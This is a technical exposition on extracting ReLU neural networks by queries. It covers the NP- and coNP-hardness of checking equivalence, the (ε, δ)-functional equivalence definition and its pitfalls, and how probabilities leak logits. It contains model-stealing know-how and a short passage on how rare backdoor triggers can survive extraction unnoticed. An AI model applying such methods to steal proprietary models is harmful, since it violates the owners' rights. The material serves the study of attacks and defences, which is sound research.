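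This number quickly becomes impractical. With 8-bit pixels and k = 10, the network has only 31 hidden neurons, but the attacker may need 256¹⁰ queries, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. At a million per second, those queries would take about 38 billion years. By contrast, Jagielski and colleagues needed about 300,000 queries to extract a trained MNIST network with 25,000 parameters.

### Checking equivalence when both sets of weights are known

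A researcher who tests an attack usually has the weights of both networks, but checking whether they are equivalent can still be impractical. Jagielski and colleagues show this with the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers v₁, …, v_d add up to a target T. No known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the length of the input.

Let the first network always return 0, and let the second have three hidden neurons:

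f₂(x) = ReLU(v·x − T + ½) − 2·ReLU(v·x − T) + ReLU(v·x − T − ½)

Here v·x stands for v₁x₁ + … + v_dx_d, and each xᵢ must be 0 or 1. Setting xᵢ to 1 selects the number vᵢ, so v·x is the sum of the selected numbers. The network is another tent, which returns ½ if the sum is T and 0 if it is any other whole number. The two networks therefore differ at some input exactly when the subset-sum problem has a solution.

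If the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and T is 11, the input (1, 0, 1) selects 3 and 8, so the second network returns ½ and the networks are not equivalent. If T is 12, no selection works because the possible sums are 0, 3, 5, 8, 11, 13 and 16, so the second network returns 0 for every selection.

Jagielski and colleagues conclude that checking equivalence is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems in which a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, such as the subset itself in subset-sum. In this construction, a subset with the required sum exists exactly when the networks are not equivalent. Finding a difference between the networks is therefore NP-hard, while confirming their equivalence is coNP-hard. The class coNP contains the problems in which a "no" answer has a short proof, such as an input on which two networks disagree.

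Equivalence checking is NP-hard only under Turing reductions, also called Cook reductions, which let a program call an equivalence checker as a subroutine and reverse its answer. A similar theorem in *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) states that deciding whether a ReLU network returns 0 on all inputs of zeros and ones is NP-hard "under Cook reduction". Under the stricter definition, which doesn't allow this reversal, NP-hardness of equivalence would imply that NP and coNP are the same class, which most researchers doubt. Either kind of NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time checker if P and NP are different, as most researchers believe.

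The construction needs a network whose weights have many digits, because subset-sum is hard only when the numbers are very large. With smaller numbers, a computer can list all the totals that subsets can reach. The proof also fails if the inputs can be fractions. With T = 12, the input (1, 1, 0.5) gives 3 + 5 + 4 = 12, and the second network returns ½ even though no subset adds up to 12.

### Checking equivalence on real-valued inputs

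For real-valued inputs, the difficulty of deciding equivalence depends on the number of hidden layers. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) shows that equivalence is decidable in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) had already given a polynomial-time test of whether such a network is zero everywhere, for networks without biases.

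The method of Stargalla and co-authors starts by placing the two networks side by side to form a single network that computes f − f̂. It then sorts the hidden neurons into groups that bend along the same line or plane. Suppose the neurons in a group receive cᵢ·g(x), where g is the same function for the whole group, and have outgoing weights aᵢ. The bend disappears if

Σ aᵢcᵢ over neurons with cᵢ > 0 = Σ aᵢcᵢ over neurons with cᵢ < 0

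If f − f̂ has any bends, the networks are not equivalent. Otherwise, f − f̂ is a linear function plus a constant, so the networks are equivalent if they agree at d + 1 points that do not all lie on one hyperplane, where d is the number of inputs.

The previous section gave an example of two equivalent networks with no obvious match between their neurons:

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(−x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

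The difference between the two networks has six neurons in three groups. In each group, both sums equal 1, so all three bends disappear. The networks also agree at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), where they return 0, 1 and 1, so they are equivalent everywhere.

The same method works on the solid cube [0,1]ᵈ. Any neuron that bends only outside the cube is always on or always off inside it, so its bend doesn't affect the comparison. Comparing the two subset-sum networks is therefore easy on the whole cube but hard on its corners alone.

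Stargalla and colleagues prove that the problem is also hard on real inputs. For any fixed number of hidden layers from two upwards, it is coNP-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems in coNP. Their proof starts from the satisfiability problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes every clause in it true. An example of a clause is "x₁ or not x₂".

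Their network has one neuron per clause, which returns 1 if the inputs are zeros and ones that violate the clause, and 0 if they satisfy it. For "x₁ or not x₂", this neuron is ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂)). The network adds a penalty t(x), which is zero when every input is 0 or 1 and negative everywhere else. With n variables, the final output is

f(x) = ReLU(t(x) + 1/(n + 1) − sum of the clause neurons)

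If an assignment satisfies the formula, the network returns 1/(n + 1) at that input. If no assignment does, the network returns 0 for all real inputs, so it is equivalent to a network that always returns zero.

The penalty handles fractional inputs. For example, no assignment satisfies all four of the clauses "x₁ or x₂", "x₁ or not x₂", "not x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂", but at (½, ½) every clause neuron returns 0. Without the penalty, the network would return ⅓ there. The penalty at this point is −1, which brings the output back to 0. All of the network's weights are 0, ±1 or ±2, so the difficulty no longer depends on very large numbers.

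The problem is easier when there are few inputs, because a program can go through the pieces on which each network is linear. But the number of pieces can grow very quickly with the number of inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the same obstacle affects related problems, such as deciding whether a network with two hidden layers computes a convex function. Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of satisfiability, the running time of any algorithm for that problem must include the network's description length raised to an exponent that grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

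### A tolerance does not make checking easier

For networks with one hidden layer, checking whether two networks are within ε of each other everywhere is harder than checking whether they are identical. Froese and colleagues prove that it is coNP-hard to decide whether such a network stays at or below a given threshold on a set of inputs. This holds for any set that contains an open region, however small. Since f − f̂ is also a network with one hidden layer, checking f − f̂ ≤ ε is already hard. On a bounded domain, one can scale the outputs so that f − f̂ ≥ −ε always holds, so checking |f − f̂| ≤ ε is hard as well.

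The program can test exact equality locally, by checking whether each bend disappears, one group of bends at a time. The maximum error is harder to compute because it depends on how all the neurons combine at the worst input, and there may be exponentially many combinations of active and inactive neurons to consider.

*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) states that, for ReLU networks in general, deciding whether two networks' outputs always stay less than ε apart is coNP-complete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) found a gap in the proof that the problem is in coNP. The proof used an input with too large an error as the short proof of a "no" answer. The repair instead specifies which neurons are active, then solves a linear programme to find such an input. The result still holds, but the same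 repair does not carry over directly to checking whether two classifiers always choose the same label.

In practice, almost every extracted network fails an exact equivalence test because rounding errors make it slightly different from its victim. Measuring the size of the difference is more useful, but it is harder than testing for exact equivalence, even for networks with a single hidden layer. Programs for measuring it can work on some networks but are likely to become very slow on others.

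### What learning from examples can achieve

Many attacks train the copy on the victim's answers instead of calculating the victim's weights. Jagielski and colleagues cite a result by Das and co-authors (2019) that limits this approach. To learn random networks of depth h whose inputs and output are each 0 or 1, any statistical-query algorithm needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with h.

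A statistical-query algorithm uses noisy averages over the data, such as the average product of an input and the output, rather than individual examples. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, largely fits this description because each step follows an average over many examples. The result therefore suggests that most learning-based attacks will struggle with deep random networks.

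Trained networks are not random, and learned copies often agree closely with their victims on ordinary data. The bound also does not cover attacks that choose individual inputs and measure the outputs precisely, as cryptanalytic attacks do when they look for bends. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that an efficient attack must either assume something about the victim or use its answers in ways that statistical queries do not allow.

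They also found that randomness in training is a practical obstacle to perfect fidelity. Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, partly because of randomness from the graphics processor. They compared 90 copies of a classifier for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and ranked the test images using different measures of how typical they were. With the measures that worked best, nearly all of the copies agreed on the more typical half of the images, but they agreed less often on unusual ones.

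### Networks that attackers can provably extract

Researchers have proved that efficient attacks exist for some classes of network, of which networks with one hidden layer are the best understood. In these networks, when inputs can be any real numbers, each neuron's output bends along a flat surface that extends across the whole input space. Nearly every straight line crosses all of these surfaces, so each neuron's bend can be detected outside any small region of inputs, unless two neurons share a surface and their bends cancel out.

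*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli et al., 2019) used this property to recover networks with one hidden layer from their gradients. It assumed that the neurons' incoming weight vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Jagielski and colleagues report that finding the bends takes on the order of h·log h gradient queries for h hidden neurons. Their own attack estimates each gradient from ordinary queries at nearby points, which takes on the order of d·h queries in total for d inputs. The network has about d·h weights, so an attack with no other information can improve on this by at most a constant factor.

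In *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021) removed the assumptions about the weights. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it guarantees only a small average squared error on inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The copy can still be badly wrong on inputs that are very unlikely under that distribution, so this guarantee is weaker than functional equivalence.

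*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2023) gives algorithms that recover the function exactly for networks with one hidden layer, as long as the weights avoid certain coincidences, and for many networks with two. For instance, they can extract most networks whose first hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the second hidden layer. The box network does not fit this description, since it has 3k neurons in its first hidden layer and only one in its second.

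Similar restrictions can make equivalence easier to check. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* gives a polynomial-time test for networks with two hidden layers if the first is no wider than the input and the weights are generic. The 80-40-20-1 network from 2020 meets the width condition, but the 10-20-20-1 network does not. The test compares the visible bends of the two networks, then checks a small set of equations and inequalities for any bend that the second layer hides. Dropping either condition makes the problem coNP-hard in general. For wider first layers, the authors expect it to stay hard even with generic weights, but have not proved this.

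The same paper estimates that an 80-40-20-1 network with randomly chosen weights has less than about a two in 100 billion chance of having any hidden symmetries. Hidden symmetries appeared to be far more common in the random networks that Grigsby and colleagues tested, but those networks had more hidden layers. Training may also favour weight patterns that are rare in random networks.

### How attacks can succeed despite the hardness results

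The hardness results show that no efficient method works for every network, but an attacker only needs one that works for the target network. Jagielski and colleagues say that any efficient attack must make assumptions that exclude cases such as the box network.

A whole region of weight settings can have this problem. If the bias of the box network's last neuron is −(k − ½) instead of −(k − 1), that neuron receives −½ or less everywhere in the cube outside the box, so small changes to any of the weights leave the output at zero there. Attacks on trained networks work because training does not normally produce a neuron that responds only to one precise combination of ten pixels. This is an empirical observation, and someone could still build such a neuron into a network on purpose.

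The allowed queries also matter. Consider a single neuron on the cube [0,1]ᵏ:

g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + … + xₖ − k + ½)

Inside the cube, the neuron is active only near the corner where every input is 1. Replacing some of the xᵢ with 1 − xᵢ moves the active region to any of the other corners, so an attacker who must stay inside the cube may need 2ᵏ − 1 queries to find the right one. If the attacker can submit any real vector, they only have to go far enough in a random direction, since about half of all directions activate the neuron. The attacks on networks with one hidden layer rely on unrestricted inputs, which a service that accepts only valid pixel values does not allow.

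An attacker can produce an equivalent copy without being able to prove that it is equivalent. The coNP-hardness results concern the proof, so they do not prevent extraction. But they do affect how researchers judge success, since a copy that differs from the victim only in a small box of inputs would probably still match it on every randomly chosen test input. For deeper networks, comparing the weights gives stronger evidence. Carlini and colleagues found that the aligned weights of their 80-40-20-1 copy closely matched the victim's, which makes an undetected box very unlikely on inputs of ordinary size.

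## The relaxed definition, term by term

Carlini and colleagues express how close a copy comes to passing the exact test f̂(x) = f(x) in Definition 1 of their 2020 paper. Two models f and f̂ are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

Pr over x ∈ S of [ |f(x) − f̂(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

The tolerance ε is the largest difference in output that still counts as a match. The failure probability δ is the largest share of inputs on which the difference may exceed ε. For example, a copy that is (0.01, 0.001)-equivalent to its victim matches the victim's output to within 0.01 on at least 99.9% of S, and its error on the remaining inputs can be any size.

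Definition 1 scores a copy by the gap between its logits and the victim's. Carlini and his co-authors present it as a formal version of fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues had mostly measured fidelity by label agreement, but in an appendix they also plotted the logit gap, which they describe as typically a stronger measure.

### Why finite precision makes a tolerance necessary

The 2020 paper describes an idealised version of its attack that produces (0, 0)-equivalent copies, assuming that a computer can store any real number exactly. The implemented version doesn't make this assumption, and its copies are not (0, 0)-equivalent.

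Both versions recover a neuron's weights from the change in slope at its critical point. In the toy network f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 4) + 1, the slope changes from 0 to 6 at x = 2. An attacker can measure this change with three queries, spaced a small step h apart:

[f(2 + h) − 2f(2) + f(2 − h)] / h = 6

With exact arithmetic, the answer is 6 however small h is. In 64-bit arithmetic, an output near 1 can be off by about 10⁻¹⁶. Dividing by h = 10⁻⁸ turns this into an error of about 10⁻⁸ in the measured slope. A larger h reduces this error, but in a network with many neurons it may move the query past another neuron's critical point, which spoils the measurement.

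These errors grow from layer to layer because the attack uses each recovered layer to reach the next. Carlini and colleagues report an error of roughly 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights and 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can prevent them from recovering the third. They added a refinement step that uses the copy to calculate where a neuron's critical points should be, searches for the true ones nearby, and solves for the weights again. This reduces the relative error in a layer's weights from about 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵ or better, or from about 3 in 100,000 to 3 in 100 billion. The remaining error still rules out a score of (0, 0).

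Papers often still state the goal in its exact form. Shen and colleagues, for example, define functionally equivalent extraction as matching the target model's raw output on every input, and credit the 2020 attack with achieving it. In practice, a claim of "functionally equivalent extraction" usually means (ε, δ)-equivalence with a very small ε.

### The domain S

Carlini and colleagues describe S in two ways. Alongside their main table of results, they describe it as the cube [0,1]ᵈ, where d is the number of inputs. Later, they describe it as the set of all x in the input space whose distance from the origin is less than d, which they say is enough to reach both sides of every neuron. If the input space is the cube, the two descriptions agree for d > 1, because no point of the cube is further than √d from the origin. But elsewhere the paper takes the input space to be all real vectors, which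 would make S a ball much larger than the cube.

The difference matters less when δ is 0, because a bound that holds at every point of the ball also holds at every point of the cube. When δ is positive, a copy that satisfies the definition on the ball may not satisfy it on the cube. The smallest network in the paper has 10 inputs, and a 10-dimensional ball of radius 10 has a volume of about 2.55 × 10¹⁰. The cube has a volume of 1, so it makes up about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ of the ball. If inputs are drawn uniformly from the ball, a copy could be wrong throughout the cube and still satisfy the definition with δ = 10⁻⁹.

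### The distribution on S

The value of δ also depends on the input distribution, which Definition 1 does not specify. The natural reading is a uniform distribution, in which each region of the input space counts in proportion to its volume.

Real images may occupy almost none of that volume. Suppose ten border pixels are always darker than 0.1, as they might be in pictures with a black background. All such pictures fit into 0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰ of the cube. A copy could be wrong on all of them and still be (0, 10⁻⁹)-equivalent to the victim under the uniform distribution. If the distribution covered only these pictures, the same copy would need δ = 1 to satisfy the definition at ε = 0.

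When δ is 0, the choice of distribution hardly matters, as long as it gives every small region of the cube some probability. ReLU networks are continuous, so if the error is above ε at one point, it is also above ε in a small region around that point, and the probability of failure is above 0. Under such a distribution, (0, 0)-equivalence on S is the same as exact functional equivalence on S.

Later papers have mostly copied the definition without adding a distribution. *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) writes ξ in place of δ and calls S an "input dataset". Chen and colleagues use the same wording in their 2026 paper on hard-label attacks. Taken literally, a dataset is a finite list of inputs, and δ = 0 would require accuracy only on those inputs. Both papers adopt a method that bounds the output error by comparing weights,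 so "dataset" probably means something broader. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) removes the ambiguity by writing x ∼ D for a stated distribution D.

One reason for the omission may be that extraction has no obvious distribution. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2020) compare the attacker to a learner who can ask for the label of any input, including inputs that would never occur naturally. They argue that average error on natural data is not an appropriate measure for such a learner. As alternatives, they describe error on uniformly drawn inputs and, for linear classifiers, the distance between the true and recovered weight vectors.

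### The error measure

Definition 1 uses the absolute difference between two raw outputs, so ε is in the same units as those outputs. Multiplying both networks' outputs by 1,000 leaves the labels unchanged but makes every ε 1,000 times larger. An ε of 10⁻⁶ is very accurate when outputs are around 1 but useless when they are around 10⁻⁶. This is a reason to use a relative error, as *Navigating the Deep* (2025) does by dividing the difference by f(x).

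The definition also assumes a single output. With several outputs, one has to choose how to combine the differences. If ten logits are each off by 0.01, the largest difference is 0.01, but the Euclidean distance between the two output vectors is about 0.032. Hasan and Vassilev leave this choice open by replacing the absolute difference with a general loss function ℓ(f(x), f̂(x)).

The relaxed definition includes some older measures as special cases. Let ℓ be 0 if the two models choose the same label and 1 if they don't, and let ε be 0. The smallest valid δ is the share of inputs on which the labels differ. Under the uniform distribution, this is the uniform error that Tramèr and colleagues estimated in 2016. Under any distribution, 1 − δ is the label fidelity.

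### A curve of valid pairs

A victim and its copy do not have just one valid pair (ε, δ). Write E for the error |f(x) − f̂(x)| at a random input. A pair is valid exactly when

Pr[E > ε] ≤ δ

Raising either number keeps a valid pair valid, so the valid pairs fill a region above a falling curve. For a given δ, the smallest valid ε is the (1 − δ) quantile of the error E, which is the smallest t such that E ≤ t with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the median error for δ = 0.5 and the 99th percentile for δ = 0.01. For δ = 0, it is the maximum error on the cube, provided every region of the cube has positive probability. For δ = 1, any two networks are (0, 1)-equivalent because the definition allows a failure on every input.

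For a worked example, take inputs drawn uniformly from [0, 1] and let

f(x) = x and f̂(x) = x + 1000·ReLU(x − 0.999)

The copy is exact up to x = 0.999. After that its error rises in a straight line and reaches 1 at x = 1. For ε between 0 and 1, the error exceeds ε when x is greater than 0.999 + ε/1000, so

Pr[E > ε] = (1 − ε)/1000

Setting ε to 0, 0.5 and 1 shows that the copy is (0, 0.001)-, (0.5, 0.0005)- and (1, 0)-equivalent to the victim. All three scores are correct, although the first makes the copy look excellent and the last makes it look poor.

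The ranking of two copies can also depend on δ. The table compares this copy with a second one, x + 0.01, whose error is 0.01 everywhere.

| δ | Smallest ε for x + 1000·ReLU(x − 0.999) | Smallest ε for x + 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.999999 | 0.01 |
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.01 |

The second copy is better for very small δ, and the first is better at δ = 0.001. Comparing two attacks by ε is therefore fair only if both scores use the same δ, domain and distribution.

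Carlini and colleagues report ε for δ = 10⁻⁹ and δ = 0. For the 80-40-20-1 network, ε is 2⁻⁴⁵·⁵ at δ = 10⁻⁹ and 2⁻⁴⁰·⁴ at δ = 0, about 34 times larger. The true gap may be smaller, since the value for δ = 0 is an upper bound on the error.

Hasan and Vassilev prefer measures that do not require a single (ε, δ) pair. They attack the feed-forward part of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and insert their copy into the original image classifier. They then report how often the two models' labels agree (over 92%), the average divergence between their class probabilities, and the mean squared difference between their centred logits.

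An average error still gives an upper bound on the curve. If the mean squared error is m, Markov's inequality implies that the pair is (ε, m/ε²)-equivalent for every positive ε. In the worked example, m is 1/3000, so the bound at ε = 0.5 is δ = 0.0013, while the true value is 0.0005. The algorithm by Chen, Klivans and Meka from the previous section guarantees a small mean squared error on Gaussian inputs, so it also guarantees (ε, δ)-equivalence on those inputs. The bound gives δ = 0 only when m is 0.

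### Copies of copies

Errors and failure probabilities add up when someone copies a copy. Suppose that f and g are (ε₁, δ₁)-equivalent, and that g and h are (ε₂, δ₂)-equivalent on the same domain and distribution. Wherever both pairs are within their tolerances, the triangle inequality gives

|f(x) − h(x)| ≤ |f(x) − g(x)| + |g(x) − h(x)| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂

The probability that at least one pair exceeds its tolerance is at most δ₁ + δ₂, so f and h are (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-equivalent. After ten rounds of copying, each with the same ε and δ, the last copy is at worst (10ε, 10δ)-equivalent to the original.

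The same rule applies to a service that rounds its outputs. Hasan and Vassilev model an oracle that rounds each output to the nearest multiple of Δ, which changes it by at most Δ/2. With three decimal places, Δ is 0.001, so the rounded outputs are (0.0005, 0)-equivalent to the victim's unrounded outputs. If a copy is (0.002, 10⁻⁶)-equivalent to the rounded outputs, it is (0.0025, 10⁻⁶)-equivalent to the victim.

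Despite its name, (ε, δ)-functional equivalence is not an equivalence relation, because it isn't transitive. If three networks always return 0, ε and 2ε respectively, each is within ε of the next, but the first and last are 2ε apart. Unlike exact equivalence, it therefore doesn't divide networks into separate classes. Error bounds add along such a chain because of the triangle inequality, so they may not add under loss functions that violate it. With squared error, for instance, the loss is 1 between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2, but 4 between 0 and 2.

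### From raw outputs to labels

Many users of a classifier only care about its labels. Consider a yes/no classifier that answers "yes" when its raw output is above 0. If the victim's output is greater than ε and the copy's is within ε of it, the copy's output is also above 0. If the victim's output is less than −ε, the copy's must be below 0. The labels can therefore differ only if the error exceeds ε or the victim's output is within ε of the threshold. This gives

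Pr[labels differ] ≤ δ + Pr[ |f(x)| ≤ ε ]

For example, let f(x) = x − 0.5 on [0, 1], with uniform inputs, and let the copy be f̂(x) = x − 0.49. The copy is (0.01, 0)-equivalent to the victim. The victim's output is within 0.01 of the threshold on 2% of inputs, so the labels can differ on at most 2%. They differ on 1%, between x = 0.49 and x = 0.5.

The second term can be large even if ε looks tiny. Suppose the victim is f(x) = 10⁻⁶·(x − 0.5) and the copy is f̂(x) = −f(x). Their outputs never differ by more than 10⁻⁶, so the copy is (10⁻⁶, 0)-equivalent to the victim. Yet it gives the opposite label at every input except x = 0.5. Reporting ε and δ therefore doesn't establish label agreement unless readers also know how often the victim's output is close to the threshold.

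With more than two classes, the margin between the two largest logits replaces the distance to the threshold. If no logit is off by more than ε, the label can change only when the margin is 2ε or less. The made-up classifier from the first section has logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for horse. Its margin is 1, so the copy also outputs "cat" as long as each logit is off by less than 0.5.

There is no similar bound in the other direction, as the previous section's example of doubled logits shows.

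### What a small δ can hide

The box network from the previous section returns zero unless k chosen pixels all have particular values. If each pixel can take p = 256 values and k is 4, the network is non-zero on at most a fraction 256⁻⁴ of the inputs, or about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A network that always returns zero is therefore (0, 10⁻⁹)-equivalent to it. An attacker can produce this copy without querying the victim, but it reproduces none of the victim's non-zero outputs.

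The zero network would still be (0, 10⁻⁹)-equivalent to the victim even if the victim returned one million inside the box, because δ depends only on the fraction of inputs where the outputs differ, not on the size of the difference. The box needs only 13 hidden neurons, so someone could add it to a large classifier. A copy of the classifier without the box would then be exact on all but a fraction of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the inputs.

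Backdoor attacks on classifiers use rare inputs in this way. The attacker trains a classifier to give a chosen label whenever an image contains a certain pattern, the trigger. Suppose the trigger is nine particular pixels all brighter than 0.9. A uniformly random image contains it with probability 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹, so a copy without the backdoor can still be (0, 10⁻⁹)-equivalent to the victim. Anyone who used this copy to check the victim for backdoors would not find the trigger. A watermark that depends on a few unusual inputs could be missing from the copy for the same reason.

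If someone compares the two models on q random inputs, the probability of finding an error above ε is at most qδ. With a million inputs and δ = 10⁻⁹, this is at most one in a thousand. But someone who knows the trigger can tell the models apart with a single query. Hasan and Vassilev mention another criterion from recent research, which is whether a tester with a limited number of queries can distinguish the copy from the victim. Whether a small δ satisfies this criterion depends on who chooses the queries.

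Using the copy to search for inputs can also lead an attacker to its errors, even if nobody planted them. In the worked example, the copy f̂(x) = x + 1000·ReLU(x − 0.999) is exact on 99.9% of inputs, but both its output and its error are largest at x = 1. An attacker searching for the input with the highest output on the copy will therefore choose this point, where the copy returns 2 and the victim returns 1. In the MNIST experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, adversarial examples still transferred perfectly, but a small δ would not have guaranteed this.

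Papers also report a score for δ = 0, which is the main reply to these concerns. Carlini and colleagues give it next to the score for δ = 10⁻⁹. Both of the 2026 papers that call S a dataset focus on δ = 0, as does *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025), which attacks networks whose neurons have a learned slope for negative inputs. At δ = 0, the error on the box counts, so the zero network's ε must be at least the height of the box, which is 1 for the basic version and one million for the enlarged one.

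This reply works for triggers inside S if someone can calculate the score. Finding the exact maximum error is impractical for large networks, so the papers usually calculate an upper bound by comparing the two sets of weights, which a real attacker could not do. The comparison also fails for some networks. Carlini and colleagues found copies with an ε of 2⁻⁴⁵ at δ = 10⁻⁹ whose weights they could not align with the victim's. Their other method for bounding the error at δ = 0 works only on small networks. If neither method works, the score for δ = 10⁻⁹ cannot rule out a hidden box.

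### The same letters in PAC learning

Readers who know learning theory may misread these scores, because PAC learning uses ε and δ differently. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the standard definition, in which a learner receives random labelled examples and returns a model. For a classifier, and assuming that the true labels come from a function the learner could in principle find, the requirement is

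Pr over training samples of [ Pr over x ∼ D of [ f̂(x) ≠ f(x) ] ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest acceptable share of wrong labels, and δ is the probability that an unrepresentative sample causes the learner to exceed it.

| | (ε, δ)-functional equivalence | PAC learning of a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Largest error that counts as a match | Largest share of inputs with the wrong label |
| δ | Largest share of inputs with an error above ε | Largest probability that learning fails |
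| What the statement describes | One finished copy | A learning method |

If a PAC learner has ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of its runs produce a model that is wrong on at most 1% of inputs. If any wrong label counts as an error, each of these models is (0, 0.01)-functionally equivalent to the true function. The δ in functional equivalence therefore corresponds to the PAC ε, and neither parameter in functional equivalence corresponds to the PAC δ.

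Confusing the two can also give the wrong idea of how many queries a score requires. Chandrasekaran and colleagues consider a classifier on a line that outputs −1 below some point and +1 above it. A learner needs on the order of 1/ε random examples to find that point with a PAC error of ε, but only about log₂(1/ε) if it can choose the inputs and use binary search. For ε = 10⁻⁹, that means roughly a billion random examples or about thirty chosen queries. An attacker who chooses queries can therefore sometimes reach a very small δ in Definition 1 with few of them.

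Because Definition 1 describes a finished copy, it doesn't cover how often an attack produces one. Carlini and colleagues tried an earlier attack by Rolnick and Körding on their 10-20-20-1 network. It failed to recover the network in ten attempts, and they recorded ε as infinite for both values of δ. Describing an attack that sometimes succeeds would require a third number, the probability that a run produces a copy with the reported score.

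## Versions for relative error and for models that return less

The ε in Definition 1 is in the units of the victim's output, so it is meaningful only if one knows how large those outputs are. Definition 1 also compares raw outputs, which many services do not return. Researchers have therefore written versions that use relative error, and others for oracles that return less than the raw output.

### Dividing by the victim's output

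*Navigating the Deep* applies to networks with a single output and divides the error by that output. Its definition calls f and f̂ (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on S if

for all x ∈ S, Pr[ |(f̂(x) − f(x)) / f(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

Multiplying both networks' outputs by 1,000 leaves this score unchanged.

The formula states a probability "for all x", but for any given x both networks return definite outputs, so the probability is 1 if the error is within ε and 0 if it isn't. Read literally, the formula would therefore require the bound to hold at every input, whatever the value of δ below 1. The paper's main result suggests that the authors meant a probability over random inputs. They report a relative error of at most 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ on 73% of the input space, which corresponds to δ = 0.27.

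Relative error can also be large where f(x) is near zero, even when the absolute error is small. Take f(x) = x − 0.5 and f̂(x) = x − 0.49 on [0, 1]. The absolute error is 0.01 everywhere, but the relative error is 0.01/|x − 0.5|, which is 2% at x = 0, 100% at x = 0.49, and grows without limit as x approaches 0.5. It exceeds 10% between x = 0.4 and x = 0.6, so with uniform inputs, ε = 0.1 requires δ = 0.2, and no finite ε is large enough for δ = 0.

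Any yes/no classifier with its threshold at zero has this problem, because its output passes through zero at the decision boundary. Rounding errors usually move the copy's boundary slightly, which makes the relative error unbounded there even if the absolute error never exceeds a trillionth. The box network from the section on exact equivalence is a worse case, because it returns exactly zero on almost all inputs, where the relative error is undefined.

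The sensitivity near zero is an advantage for yes/no classifiers. If the relative error at x is below 1, f̂(x) has the same sign as f(x), so the classifier and its copy give the same label. A relative score with ε < 1 therefore limits the share of label disagreements to δ, without the extra term that the absolute score needs for inputs near the threshold. The relative score also detects the sign-reversed copy from the previous section, f̂(x) = −f(x), because its relative error is 2 wherever f(x) is not zero, however small the outputs are.

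For networks that predict a quantity, relative error depends on where the scale has its zero. If the victim predicts 20 °C and the copy predicts 21 °C, the relative error is 5%. In kelvin, the same error is 0.34%. One could instead divide every error by a single number, such as the standard deviation of the victim's outputs over S. The standard deviation scales with the units, doesn't change when a constant is added to the outputs, and is zero only if the outputs are constant.

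### What probabilities reveal

An attacker who sees raw outputs can in principle determine the whole function, including its scale. In *Beyond Scalar Probes*, Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) point out that the rescaling symmetry does not apply to the output layer, because no later layer can compensate for the change. Doubling the final weights and biases doubles every output, so an attacker could detect the change with a single query, unless the output for that query is zero.

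Probabilities reveal almost as much. A network with one output usually turns it into a score with the sigmoid function, q = 1/(1 + exp(−f(x))). The attacker can reverse this step:

f(x) = ln(q/(1 − q))

For example, a score of 0.731 corresponds to a raw output of about 1. In exact arithmetic, inverting the score q recovers f(x). In 64-bit arithmetic, q rounds to 1 once f(x) exceeds about 37, so all larger outputs give the same score.

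With several classes, the softmax function hides a common shift. Adding t to every logit multiplies each exp(zᵢ) by exp(t), and this factor cancels when softmax divides by the sum. The logits 2, 1 and −1 for cat, dog and horse give the probabilities 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, and so do the logits 102, 101 and 99. The attacker can recover only the differences:

zᵢ − zⱼ = ln(qᵢ/qⱼ)

Here ln(0.705/0.259) is about 1 and ln(0.705/0.035) is about 3.

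The shift can vary from input to input because softmax processes each input separately, so the unknown is a function t(x). For example, in a ten-class network with 32 neurons in its last hidden layer, adding the same 32 weights and the same bias to all ten output neurons changes every logit but no probability. The probabilities therefore leave 33 degrees of freedom in the output layer undetermined.

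*Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* handles this by using the first class as a reference and subtracting its output neuron's weights and bias from those of every output neuron. Output j then becomes zⱼ − z₁, which the attacker can calculate from the probabilities, so a raw-output attack can proceed as usual. In the example, the adjusted logits are 0, −1 and −3. The paper states its general goal as f̂(x) = f(x) for every x, but its attack on scores recovers a network equivalent to the adjusted victim. This copy gives the right probabilities for every input, but its logits differ from the original's.

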